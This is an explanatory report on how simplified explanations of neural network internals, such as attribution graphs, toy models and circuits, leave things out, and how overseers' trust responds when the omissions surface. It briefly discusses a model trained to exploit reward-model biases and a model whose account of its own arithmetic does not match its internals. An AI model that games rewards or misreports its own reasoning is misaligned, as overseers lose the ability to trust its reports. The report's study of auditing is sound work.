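# Partial explanations of neural network internals given to overseers, and trust when their omissions come to light

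## Who gives partial explanations of neural networks to whom, and what trust means here

A schematic explanation is a simplified account of how a neural network works internally, presented as partial. AI companies and researchers give these explanations to overseers: auditors, regulators, board members, safety reviewers and, increasingly, other AI systems that do part of this work. An overseer has to judge a model from what the developer provides, and may later learn what the explanation left out. The question is whether trust survives that discovery, and whether it should.

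Suppose an auditor must decide whether a language model works out its answers or repeats associations it learned in training. The developer provides a one-page diagram of how the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An arrow runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and arrows run from both "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". The developer says that the diagram is incomplete. The auditor concludes that the model finds the state first and then the capital, and signs off. A month later, the auditor learns that the model also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

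The auditor is invented, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the mechanism when they traced this prompt through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They warned that their graph "simplifies the true mechanisms considerably", but they did report the direct connection, which the page in the scene leaves out.

Handovers like this one are becoming common. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that Anthropic researchers used machine-written descriptions of a model's internal states to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and gave the same tool to AI auditing agents. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued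 that they fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had pledged. In December Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards present-day safety work, which includes explaining the causes of misbehaviour to the public. These explanations are reaching a wider audience, so more of the people who receive them will be unable to check them.

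### What is inside a network, and why a page cannot hold it

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to improve the outputs. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Some layers move information between token positions, and others process it at each position using units called neurons. The values computed along the way are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each prompt.

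The developer can print out all of these numbers, but the printout would explain almost nothing. Nobody wrote the procedure that the weights encode, and the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something a person can name, such as Texas. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute network with 30 million features to imitate the original. For a single prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others and the output. They removed the weaker parts, grouped related features by hand and named each group. The boxes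 on the auditor's page are groups of this kind.

Every step in that process discards something. Better tools would discard less, but a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, and a one-page diagram has room for perhaps a dozen boxes. Anthropic reports that even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes a general three-way trade-off between how simple an approximation is, how wide a range of cases it covers and how accurate it is. An explanation with complete coverage and accuracy would have to reproduce the whole network.

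Explanations can have gaps for reasons other than complexity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside verification of the leading developers' safety claims, notes that many relevant details are legitimately confidential. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) presents a formal model in which explanation can fail even between rational, honest parties who communicate perfectly. An overseer therefore cannot infer bad faith from a gap alone.

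### Omission, distortion and what makes an omission matter

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, a study of explanations for a music recommender, borrowed the terms soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth") from formal logic. A designer can lower either one without changing the other, since omitting information reduces completeness and distorting it reduces soundness.

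| Term | Meaning | In the Dallas diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | How far each statement in the explanation is true of the network | The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" is sound: when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened |
| Completeness | How much of the network the explanation describes | Very low: a few boxes, for a single prompt |
| Omission | Something true of the network that the explanation leaves out | The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" |
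| Distortion | A statement in the explanation that is false of the network | The plain label "Texas", when one of the features behind it responds to text about Texas law and government |
| Material omission | An omission that would have changed the overseer's decision | The direct connection, if the auditor signed off because the model "uses no shortcuts" |

The last row depends on the auditor as much as on the network. Suppose the auditor had asked only whether the Texas step affects the answer. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento", so the step does affect the answer. Knowing about the direct connection would not have changed that verdict, but it matters a great deal to an auditor who believes the two-step route is the only one. The importance of the distortion also depends on the case. The researchers judged the legal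 side of that Texas feature largely irrelevant for this prompt and possibly quite important for others. Whoever draws the diagram therefore has to decide what to cut without always knowing what decision it will be used for.

### Trust in the explanation, in the people and in the model

When the auditor hears about the direct connection, it is unclear what they should trust less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes trust in an AI assistant from trust in its developers. In an audit, the auditor must also decide whether to trust the explanation. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gives a reason to separate that decision from trust in the model. An AI agent's coherent rationale for overriding a fraud classifier inspired confidence but did not reflect better judgement, so people can rely on an output and its explanation to different degrees.

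In the Dallas case, the auditor might lose trust only in the explanation. The auditor would stop using the diagram to settle questions about shortcuts, but could still trust the developer, who said it was incomplete, and the model, which still names the right capital. If an internal email then showed that the developer had proposed cutting the connection because it didn't fit the story, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the developer too, even though the arrows in the diagram are as accurate as before and the model has not changed.

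Trust in the model can also fall on its own. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, an automatic grader used in training. One feature representing those biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. A developer might leave such a feature off a diagram, thinking it was background, and report it as soon as they realised what it represented. The auditor could then reasonably trust the model much less without thinking any worse of the developer.

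### High trust and well-placed trust

A fall in trust after such a discovery is only sometimes harmful. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) helps tell when by distinguishing trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a model's ability to keep a particular commitment. The paper calls this commitment a contract, and examples include answering correctly or not discriminating by race. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it. To test this, the paper proposes measuring trust, making the model really better or worse, and measuring trust again. Trust produced by an attractive interface will not change. The same reasoning applies to distrust, and when a model cannot keep a commitment, its developer should want warranted distrust.

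Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, show that accurate information about a model can increase trust in it without justifying that trust. They built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The 83 online participants whose answers they analysed saw varying amounts of accurate information about the model, none of which disclosed that it used only race and gender. One item was its accuracy, 93.7 percent, which is lower than the 94.8 percent it would have scored by predicting a pass for everybody. Participants who saw the most material followed the model's prediction 82.6 percent of the time, against 69.5 percent for the others, and rated their trust in it at 25.3 on average, against 16.8 among those who saw the least. No participant worked out the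 rule. The explanation was sound in the narrow sense that every item was correct, but the omission was about as material as an omission can be. The experiment ended without participants learning what the explanation had left out. If they had learned it, a steep fall in trust would have been the right response.

Suppose trust and trustworthiness both run from 0 to 1, and the error is the distance between them. If a model's trustworthiness is 0.6 and the auditor's trust is 0.9, the error is 0.3. If the auditor's trust drops to 0.65 after the omissions are revealed, it has fallen by 0.25 and the error has shrunk to 0.05. If it drops to 0.3 instead, the error is 0.3 again, but now the auditor trusts the model too little. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) links too much trust to misuse of a system and too little to neglect of a useful one. The size of the fall in trust doesn't show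 whether the auditor now trusts the model too much or too little, so an independent estimate of the model's trustworthiness is also needed.

Such estimates are easier to get for a model's answers than for its internals. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that a user judged correct. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave points for and against the answer. Ratings of trust alone are a weaker guide. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people who used a display of a chatbot's internal activity trusted the system more afterwards but were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. The paper presents this as a good sign because the display had not made them overconfident. The result is less reassuring if, as Jacovi and colleagues hold, the point of trusting a model is to anticipate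 what it will do.

### Three cases of disclosure

The comparison that matters for schematic explanations is between three ways of handing over the same page.

If the omission is undisclosed, the auditor receives only the Dallas diagram. A general disclosure adds a sentence such as the one Lindsey and colleagues attached to their graph, or a single qualifying word, as when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. A specific disclosure adds a note under the diagram that a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" also exists but is not shown.

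If the developer disclosed nothing, the auditor later learns both that the connection exists and that the developer kept quiet about it. If the developer gave a general warning, the auditor already knew that something was missing, but not what. If the developer listed the specific omission, the auditor is not surprised by it, and any loss of trust comes before the decision and can still inform it. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. A general warning supplies none of this, and it applies equally well to a harmless diagram and a dangerously misleading one. Specific disclosure is also limited, since developers can list only the gaps they know about.

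### Nearby tests and stand-in evidence

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have run this comparison on people or AI systems that audit AI models, though several recent studies come close. In one of them, *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 policy passages. One version of the task supplied evidence from inside another model, with caveats attached to the entries. In a control version, Yoo swapped in evidence from a different passage without telling the auditing model. The auditing model cited almost as much evidence per report when the evidence was wrong (9.65 pieces) as when it was right (10.13). Human reviewers scored 39 of the 60 control reports high for both correctness and misuse of evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. These results are discouraging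 for general caveats, but Yoo did not test the effect of the caveats themselves, and a stronger model might well do better. The study also did not measure trust or the effect of revealing omissions.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), the 71 human auditors often accepted AI-drafted assessments with little change. This suggests that an omission could pass through an audit unnoticed, but nobody told the auditors afterwards what a draft had missed, so the study could not show how that would affect their trust. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes auditing games, in which investigators look for a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model, as scoring an interpretability tool by how much it helps the investigator. That score does not show whether trust in the tool would survive a correction.

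Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, varied what they told 418 members of the British public about an AI system that classifies skin lesions. They told one group beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot. This disclosure was specific, but it concerned a weakness in the model and its outputs rather than a gap in a diagram. It had small and inconsistent effects on how well trust matched performance. When participants rated their trust case by case, the set of 15 cases they saw accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in that match, and the differences in what the researchers had told them added about 3 percent.

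In place of the missing experiment, this report draws on philosophers' work on when a scientific simplification is legitimate, research on "lies-to-children" in teaching, experiments from other fields in which people discover an omission or overstatement, user studies of simplified explanations, and the record of what auditors receive and which published explanations later research corrected. Many participants in the experiments are students or members of the public with little at stake. An auditor has a professional duty to doubt, can ask for more material, and will probably deal with the same developer again next year. The habit of doubt might soften the shock of discovering an omission, but the continuing relationship could make it worse, because an auditor who feels misled once has to reconsider everything the developer provided earlier.

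## What toy models and attribution graphs leave out

Researchers produced the Dallas diagram by training a second network, freezing part of the first and discarding most of what they found. Each step left out something different, and an auditor who knows the steps can make a reasonable guess at what a given diagram is missing. Toy models, the other common kind of schematic explanation, are simpler to judge. A toy model is a very small network that researchers build to show one mechanism thought to occur in large ones. They can describe all of the small network, but that description doesn't cover the large model itself.

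### Superposition in a network of fifteen numbers

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data to show how single neurons can come to respond to several unrelated things. A network can store more features than it has dimensions (separate numbers to store them in) if the features overlap. They call this superposition.

The toy takes in a list, x, in which each entry gives the strength of one feature from 0 to 1. A table of weights, W, compresses the list into fewer numbers, and the same table turned on its side, Wᵀ, expands it again. The network then adds a fixed correction, b, to each entry and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

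x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to bring the output x' as close as possible to x. Each stored feature ends up with its own direction in the compressed space. Features at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a two-dimensional space has room for only two such directions. When Elhage and colleagues gave a two-dimensional toy model five features that were usually active together, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 percent of the time, the model stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

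If five features have directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart, the interference between two features is the cosine of the angle between them. This is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features 144 degrees apart. Setting every entry of b to −0.31 cancels the interference from one neighbour.

If one feature is active at strength 1, the toy model outputs 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 for it. Its neighbours come out at 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two come out negative, so the ReLU sets them to 0. The output identifies the right feature but understates its strength. If two features 144 degrees apart are active, each comes out at 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU turns into 0. The feature between them comes out at 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, although it isn't active. If two neighbouring features are active, both come out at almost exactly 1. If all five are active, their directions cancel out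 and the model outputs 0 for every feature.

Training settles on this arrangement because features are rarely active together. When each of the five features is inactive 90 percent of the time, 59 percent of inputs contain no active feature, 33 percent contain one, and 8 percent contain two or more. If the features are equally important and appear one at a time at full strength, dropping three of them gives a total squared error of 3 over the five inputs, while the pentagon gives five times 0.31², or about 0.48. When all five are active at once, the pentagon's error is 5, compared with 3 for dropping three features.

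This toy has ten weights and five corrections, so an overseer can check every statement about it with a calculator. The risk is in applying those statements to a large model. Elhage and colleagues built three assumptions into their data: each feature is usually inactive, there are more features than neurons, and some features matter more than others. They also chose the features themselves. Nobody has a full list of features for a large model, or an agreed definition of what counts as one. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that any large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron, and conceded that this was slightly circular.

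The same patterns appeared in a toy model with 80 features and 20 dimensions, but its data were artificial too. The researchers suspected that the neat geometry was partly a quirk of the toy, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". An overseer who has worked through the pentagon understands why neurons respond to mixtures of features, but still doesn't know how many features a commercial model stores, which ones interfere with each other, or how often that interference changes an answer. A developer's warning that "this is only a toy" is true but could hardly be more specific, since nobody has measured how much the toy differs from a real model.

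### From a real model to a one-page graph

Attribution graphs start from a real model and a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Dallas diagram and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer research model.

The researchers trained a substitute, built from features, for the model's multilayer perceptrons, the layers that contain its neurons. Training penalised the substitute for failing to reproduce the perceptrons' outputs and for using many features at once. Haiku's substitute had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. The smaller model's substitute had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5 percent. When this smaller substitute ran on its own, its predicted next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which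 were moderately hard ones that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

The features miss part of what the perceptrons do, which Ameisen and colleagues call "dark matter". Even a substitute that matched the perceptrons' outputs perfectly could reach them by a different route. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a substitute that handled each layer separately showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other. The researchers' preferred substitute, which can write to many layers at once, collapsed these repeated steps. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents how the original model works if that model does run the loop.

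Next, the researchers freeze attention, the part of the model that moves information between token positions. They record which positions the model drew information from on this prompt and hold that pattern fixed, along with some rescaling steps. This makes the mathematics tractable, because the input to each feature becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features. It also removes any explanation of why the model drew on those positions. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt".

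The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to text following "(b)", but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers searched separately and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, but much of their account of how these work is conjecture. They report many cases in which frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless". Multiple-choice tests are a common way to evaluate models, so overseers will encounter this omission.

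To make the substitute match the original on the chosen prompt, the researchers then add back whatever it got wrong, layer by layer and position by position. Each correction becomes an error node. It has arrows leading out but none leading in, and nobody can read its contents. The outputs match exactly only because of these corrections. The researchers could still find a mechanism in most of the published examples. But when Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software in which the capitals and spelling were scrambled, they could not trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

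The strength of an arrow in an attribution graph is the activity of the feature it leaves multiplied by the weight of the connection. An inactive feature has an activity of zero, so it doesn't appear in the graph, even when its inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and these turn off when the model recognises a famous name. Explaining why Haiku invented an answer requires finding out what turned them off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They have no general way to search tens of millions of inactive features for the few that would have mattered.

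A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. By default they keep the nodes that carry about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the arrows that carry about 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in five hundred of the arrows. They chose the cut-offs by hand and call them arbitrary. Pruning removes many weak influences, whether or not their combined effect matters.

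What remains may still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers merge features by hand when they play the same part on the prompt. In one example, the model completes an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers put all three in one box. The "Michael Jordan" box in another diagram is looser and includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Grouping hides such differences, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that it probably loses information.

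Finally, each box needs a name. A researcher reads texts that activate the features inside it and writes down what the texts seem to have in common. Arithmetic is one of the few areas where these names can be checked thoroughly, because anyone can test a feature on every possible sum. The researchers found that they had made numerous mistakes, such as taking one feature to represent sums ending in 5 when it responded only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expected to do worse on features connected with refusing requests, because those features differ subtly and their names can't be checked against known answers.

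### What the scores count

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on readable features and how much on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from features or the prompt, with more weight given to nodes that affect the output more. Before calculating either score, they ignore the signs of the arrows and rescale them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. An arrow that suppresses a feature counts as much as an equally strong one that excites it.

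Suppose a graph has one input, two features (F1 and F2), one error node and one output, with these arrows:

- F1 gets all of its influence from the input (1.0).
- F2 gets 0.6 from F1 and 0.4 from the error node.
- The output gets 0.3 from F1, 0.5 from F2 and 0.2 from the error node.

The replacement score is the sum of the contributions from every route between the input and the output, where each contribution is the product of the weights on the route's arrows. The route through F1 alone contributes 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3, and the route through F1 and then F2 contributes 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The replacement score is therefore 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 starts at the error node.

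The completeness score weights each node by its influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1, F2 has 0.5, and F1 has 0.6, the total of its two routes. The readable share of incoming influence is 0.8 for the output, 0.6 for F2 and 1.0 for F1. The weighted average is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1.0) ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.6) = 1.7 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.81. This is higher than the replacement score because F2 gets partial credit for the readable part of its input.

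Pruned nodes count as errors. If the researchers remove F2, the replacement score falls to 0.3 and the completeness score to 0.46.

One real graph scored almost the same as this invented one. The smaller model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", and its graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. When the researchers used a substitute that handled each layer separately, completeness barely changed, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. If a developer reported only completeness, the two graphs would look about equally good.

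Pruning typically costs about 20 percent of the completeness score. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues show how the loss grows as the graph shrinks:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Even the smallest of these graphs has more nodes than a one-page diagram has boxes, although one box can hold several nodes. The researchers chose not to score the hand-drawn diagrams because these omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. An overseer who sees a diagram beside a completeness score of 0.70 should therefore ask which graph was scored.

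The completeness score is also much narrower than completeness in the ordinary sense. Error nodes lower it, but frozen attention doesn't, because the graph leaves out the reasons for an attention pattern. The "Aunt Sally" graph could score well while missing the main thing to explain, which is why the model attends where it does.

The team that traced the Dallas prompt estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this was hard to quantify. Developers are more likely to show an overseer a graph from that quarter than one from the rest, and the overseer could not tell from the graph how many failures came before it.

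None of these measures shows whether the arrows accurately describe the original model. To test that, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. Over 20 prompts, the predicted and measured influences between features had a rank correlation of 0.72, which is good but far from exact. When they disturbed the original and substitute models in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, then diverged as errors built up.

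Some of these tests are also easier to pass than they look. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature is almost certain to weaken any feature it feeds directly, so only the indirect effects are informative. The switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is therefore better evidence than the weakening of the Texas features, which was almost guaranteed if the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" is direct.

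### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is the clearest example of what a graph can reveal, because the graph conflicts with the model's own explanation of how it adds. The researchers gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found several parallel paths. One path uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which supports answers ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum, with features for "about 30" and "about 59" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. A third path works at a precision between the two. The last layers combine the results to produce 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

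The model needs intermediate features that recognise particular pairs of numbers, such as "6 plus 9", before it can represent their total. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose that one feature, in a single step, responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The weighted sums for those two pairs add up to the same total as the weighted sums for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two are both above the threshold, at least one of the others must be as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum that isn't 5.

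Ameisen and colleagues then suppressed features in each path. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should have given 92, and the researchers warned against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted that path but not the last-digit path. The evidence for separate paths is strong, but the details of how they combine are less certain.

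According to Anthropic, when Claude is asked how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying. Most likely, the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and separately learned to do it by whatever method worked. There is no sign that it was hiding anything.

The three-path diagram omits the maths-problem features and much else, but the experiments support its main structure. The carrying story is more familiar and convincing, and complete enough to work through on paper, but it is false as a description of the network. An overseer who checked the diagram by asking the model would be using a false account to correct a partly right one.

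### An attribution graph is not the computation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that an attribution graph would be an incomplete explanation even if it had no error nodes. In their view, a full explanation of a network's behaviour is an algorithm essentially equivalent to the network's own, which someone could use to work out the output. An attribution graph alone isn't enough for that, because it records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular prompt but leaves out the rule that connects them.

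An attribution graph drawn for one prompt may not show how a node combines its inputs. For example, a node that takes two inputs, both equal to 1, and produces 2 might be adding them, or it might be multiplying them and doubling the result. Either way, each input accounts for half of the influence, so the arrows look identical. If one input changes to 0, the adding node produces 1 and the multiplying node produces 0, but an overseer cannot tell from the original graph which to expect.

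Bushnaq and colleagues make this criticism of their own graphs. They studied a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and split the model's own weights into simple pieces instead of training a substitute. They looked for a split in which only a few pieces matter on any given input, so that removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged. This avoids one weakness of substitutes, which can reproduce a model's outputs in ways unrelated to how the model works. As an extreme case, they describe a decomposition with a separate piece for every text in the training data, which would match the model perfectly on those texts but amount to a giant lookup table.

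Their results also show that parts that look safe to leave out of an explanation individually may not be safe to leave out together. The researchers searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal would change the model's predictions the most. After 20 steps of searching, the change was 0.83 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions. After 320 steps it was 40.2, a drastic change. Such combinations may be very rare in practice, and the researchers doubt that a useful explanation has to hold up against every one of them.

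How much the argument matters depends on what the overseer is trying to decide. Bushnaq and colleagues still regard attribution graphs as a useful basic picture of how information flows, which may be enough for an overseer who wants to know what influenced a particular answer. Auditors more often need to know what a model will do on untried prompts, and for that they need the rule. Ameisen and colleagues had already conceded part of the point when they wrote that their graphs are valid only locally, for the prompt at hand. Philosophers of science have studied whether this kind of simplification is legitimate in other fields.

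*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also suggests that a future version of its method might let readers choose the level of detail, from a short description that uses only the most important pieces to one that recovers the model's full performance. Overseers could then see what each simplification had removed.

### Labels by machine, and two levels of detail side by side

Researchers who knew the method well grouped and named the features in the first graphs. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but found human ones more reliable. Language models now do more of this work. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, a free software library for drawing these graphs. They note that either a person or a language model can label a feature, and that the best way to evaluate the labels remains an open question. *Automated Attribution Graph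 Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes software that selects 200 to 700 features from as many as 5,000 and merges them into named groups.

Automation makes it possible to produce graphs in bulk, but the graphs may not show who or what wrote the text on them. It has also made scores harder to compare. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines completeness as the share of incoming influence that comes from *grouped* features, whereas the original score counts every feature in the graph. An overseer comparing a 0.7 from one tool with a 0.7 from another may be comparing different quantities.

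Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, print coarse and fine descriptions of the same text side by side, showing what changes when researchers simplify on purpose. A standard attribution graph has separate nodes for every token, so it becomes unmanageable in a long conversation. The researchers averaged a model's activity over a whole turn and looked for features in the average, which gives a graph with nodes for each turn. Claude labeled each feature after reading the 25 examples that activated it most.

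In one example, a chatbot says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The token-by-token features recorded digits and numerical reasoning. The averaged features included one for wrong answers to this sort of puzzle and another for confidently stated mathematical errors. The simpler, averaged description therefore included the fact a safety reviewer would most want, which the more detailed one omitted.

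Der and colleagues picked their examples for their striking contrast, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Averaging also loses information about individual tokens. When the researchers tried to rebuild the activity at each token from the averaged features, the error was 1.8 times the size of the signal, which is worse than guessing zero everywhere. The averaged features can support a claim about the tone or correctness of a whole reply, but not one about which word set off a response. Printing both versions lets the reader see this directly, and few developers would find it hard to print a one-page diagram alongside the pruned graph behind it.

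### Which omissions a developer can name

For each step described above, a developer could give the overseer some specific information, but nobody yet knows how to supply other information about that step.

| Source of the omission | What a developer could state | What nobody can yet state |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | The assumptions built into it | How far its behaviour carries over to a large model |
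| Substitute network | How closely its outputs match the original's | Whether it follows the same route throughout |
| Frozen attention | Which positions the model drew on | Why it drew on them, except in a few cases |
| Error nodes | Where they are and how much influence they carry | What they contain |
| Inactive features | Any that a comparison of prompts has turned up | Which of the millions of others would have mattered |
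| Pruning | Every node and arrow removed | Which combinations of weak influences matter |
| Grouping and labels | The features in each box, and who or what named them | Exactly what each feature responds to |

The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" belongs in the middle column, because the researchers' graph included it. The same goes for the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan box. An overseer who later discovers such an omission can fairly ask why nobody mentioned it.

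However, a complete list of omissions would be little more useful to an overseer than no list, because pruning alone can remove hundreds of nodes and many thousands of arrows. Someone has to choose the few omissions that matter to the decision at hand. For example, an auditor who asks whether the model treats two groups of people differently needs the features inside the boxes more than a list of direct connections.

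For items in the right-hand column, a developer can at best report how large the gap is and where it occurs. An auditor who reads "Error nodes carry 40 percent of the influence, most of it from the second sentence" still learns where to be careful. Research also moves items out of this column, as the comparison between Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin did for the features that Haiku uses to decline a question.

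The gaps are probably largest where an overseer has most reason to look. Substitute networks are trained on ordinary text and match the original model least well on strange prompts, the kind people write to get around its safeguards. A safety reviewer looking at the scrambled request for password-stealing software would want to know what triggered the refusal and whether another spelling would have avoided it. The developer could report at most that the tracing stops at the scrambled words.

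## Published explanations that later research corrected

Interpretability researchers published partial explanations, with stated limits, well before auditors began to receive them. Other researchers later tested some of these explanations and found them wrong or less complete than they had seemed. Four cases are documented well enough to compare the stated limits with what turned out to be wrong.

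### How GPT-2 picks the right name

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

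To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three different names. The average preserves what the sentences have in common, such as their grammar, and removes the information about which name is repeated. With these replacements, the model kept 87 percent of its original preference for "Mary" over "John".

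Wang and colleagues reported the gaps in their explanation themselves. When they disabled the main name-copying heads, the preference fell by only 5 percent because backup heads took over. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model most differently. The largest difference they found was 3.09, compared with a normal preference of 3.56. They also said they didn't understand the role of the perceptron layers, although the model fails at the task without them.

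Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the 87 percent score for Wang and colleagues' circuit depended heavily on how the test was set up. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by switching off whole heads. When Miller and colleagues kept only the listed connections, the median score rose well above 100 percent, so the circuit typically gave the right name a larger lead than the full model did. Other reasonable test setups lowered the score.

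The circuit's score also depended on whether percentages were calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a score of 100 percent, even though the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the real data, where the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

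They also argued that what the circuit explains depends partly on how researchers switch off heads. Replacing outputs with averages preserves the signal that a name should come next, so the 87 percent covers only the choice between names. Setting the outputs to zero would test both the prediction that a name comes next and the choice of which name.

From the original warnings, readers could expect missing parts, but not a faithfulness score that changed with the method used to measure it or a circuit that failed on individual sentences. An auditor told that the circuit was "87 percent faithful, with some heads missing" would probably have assumed it worked about that well on a typical sentence.

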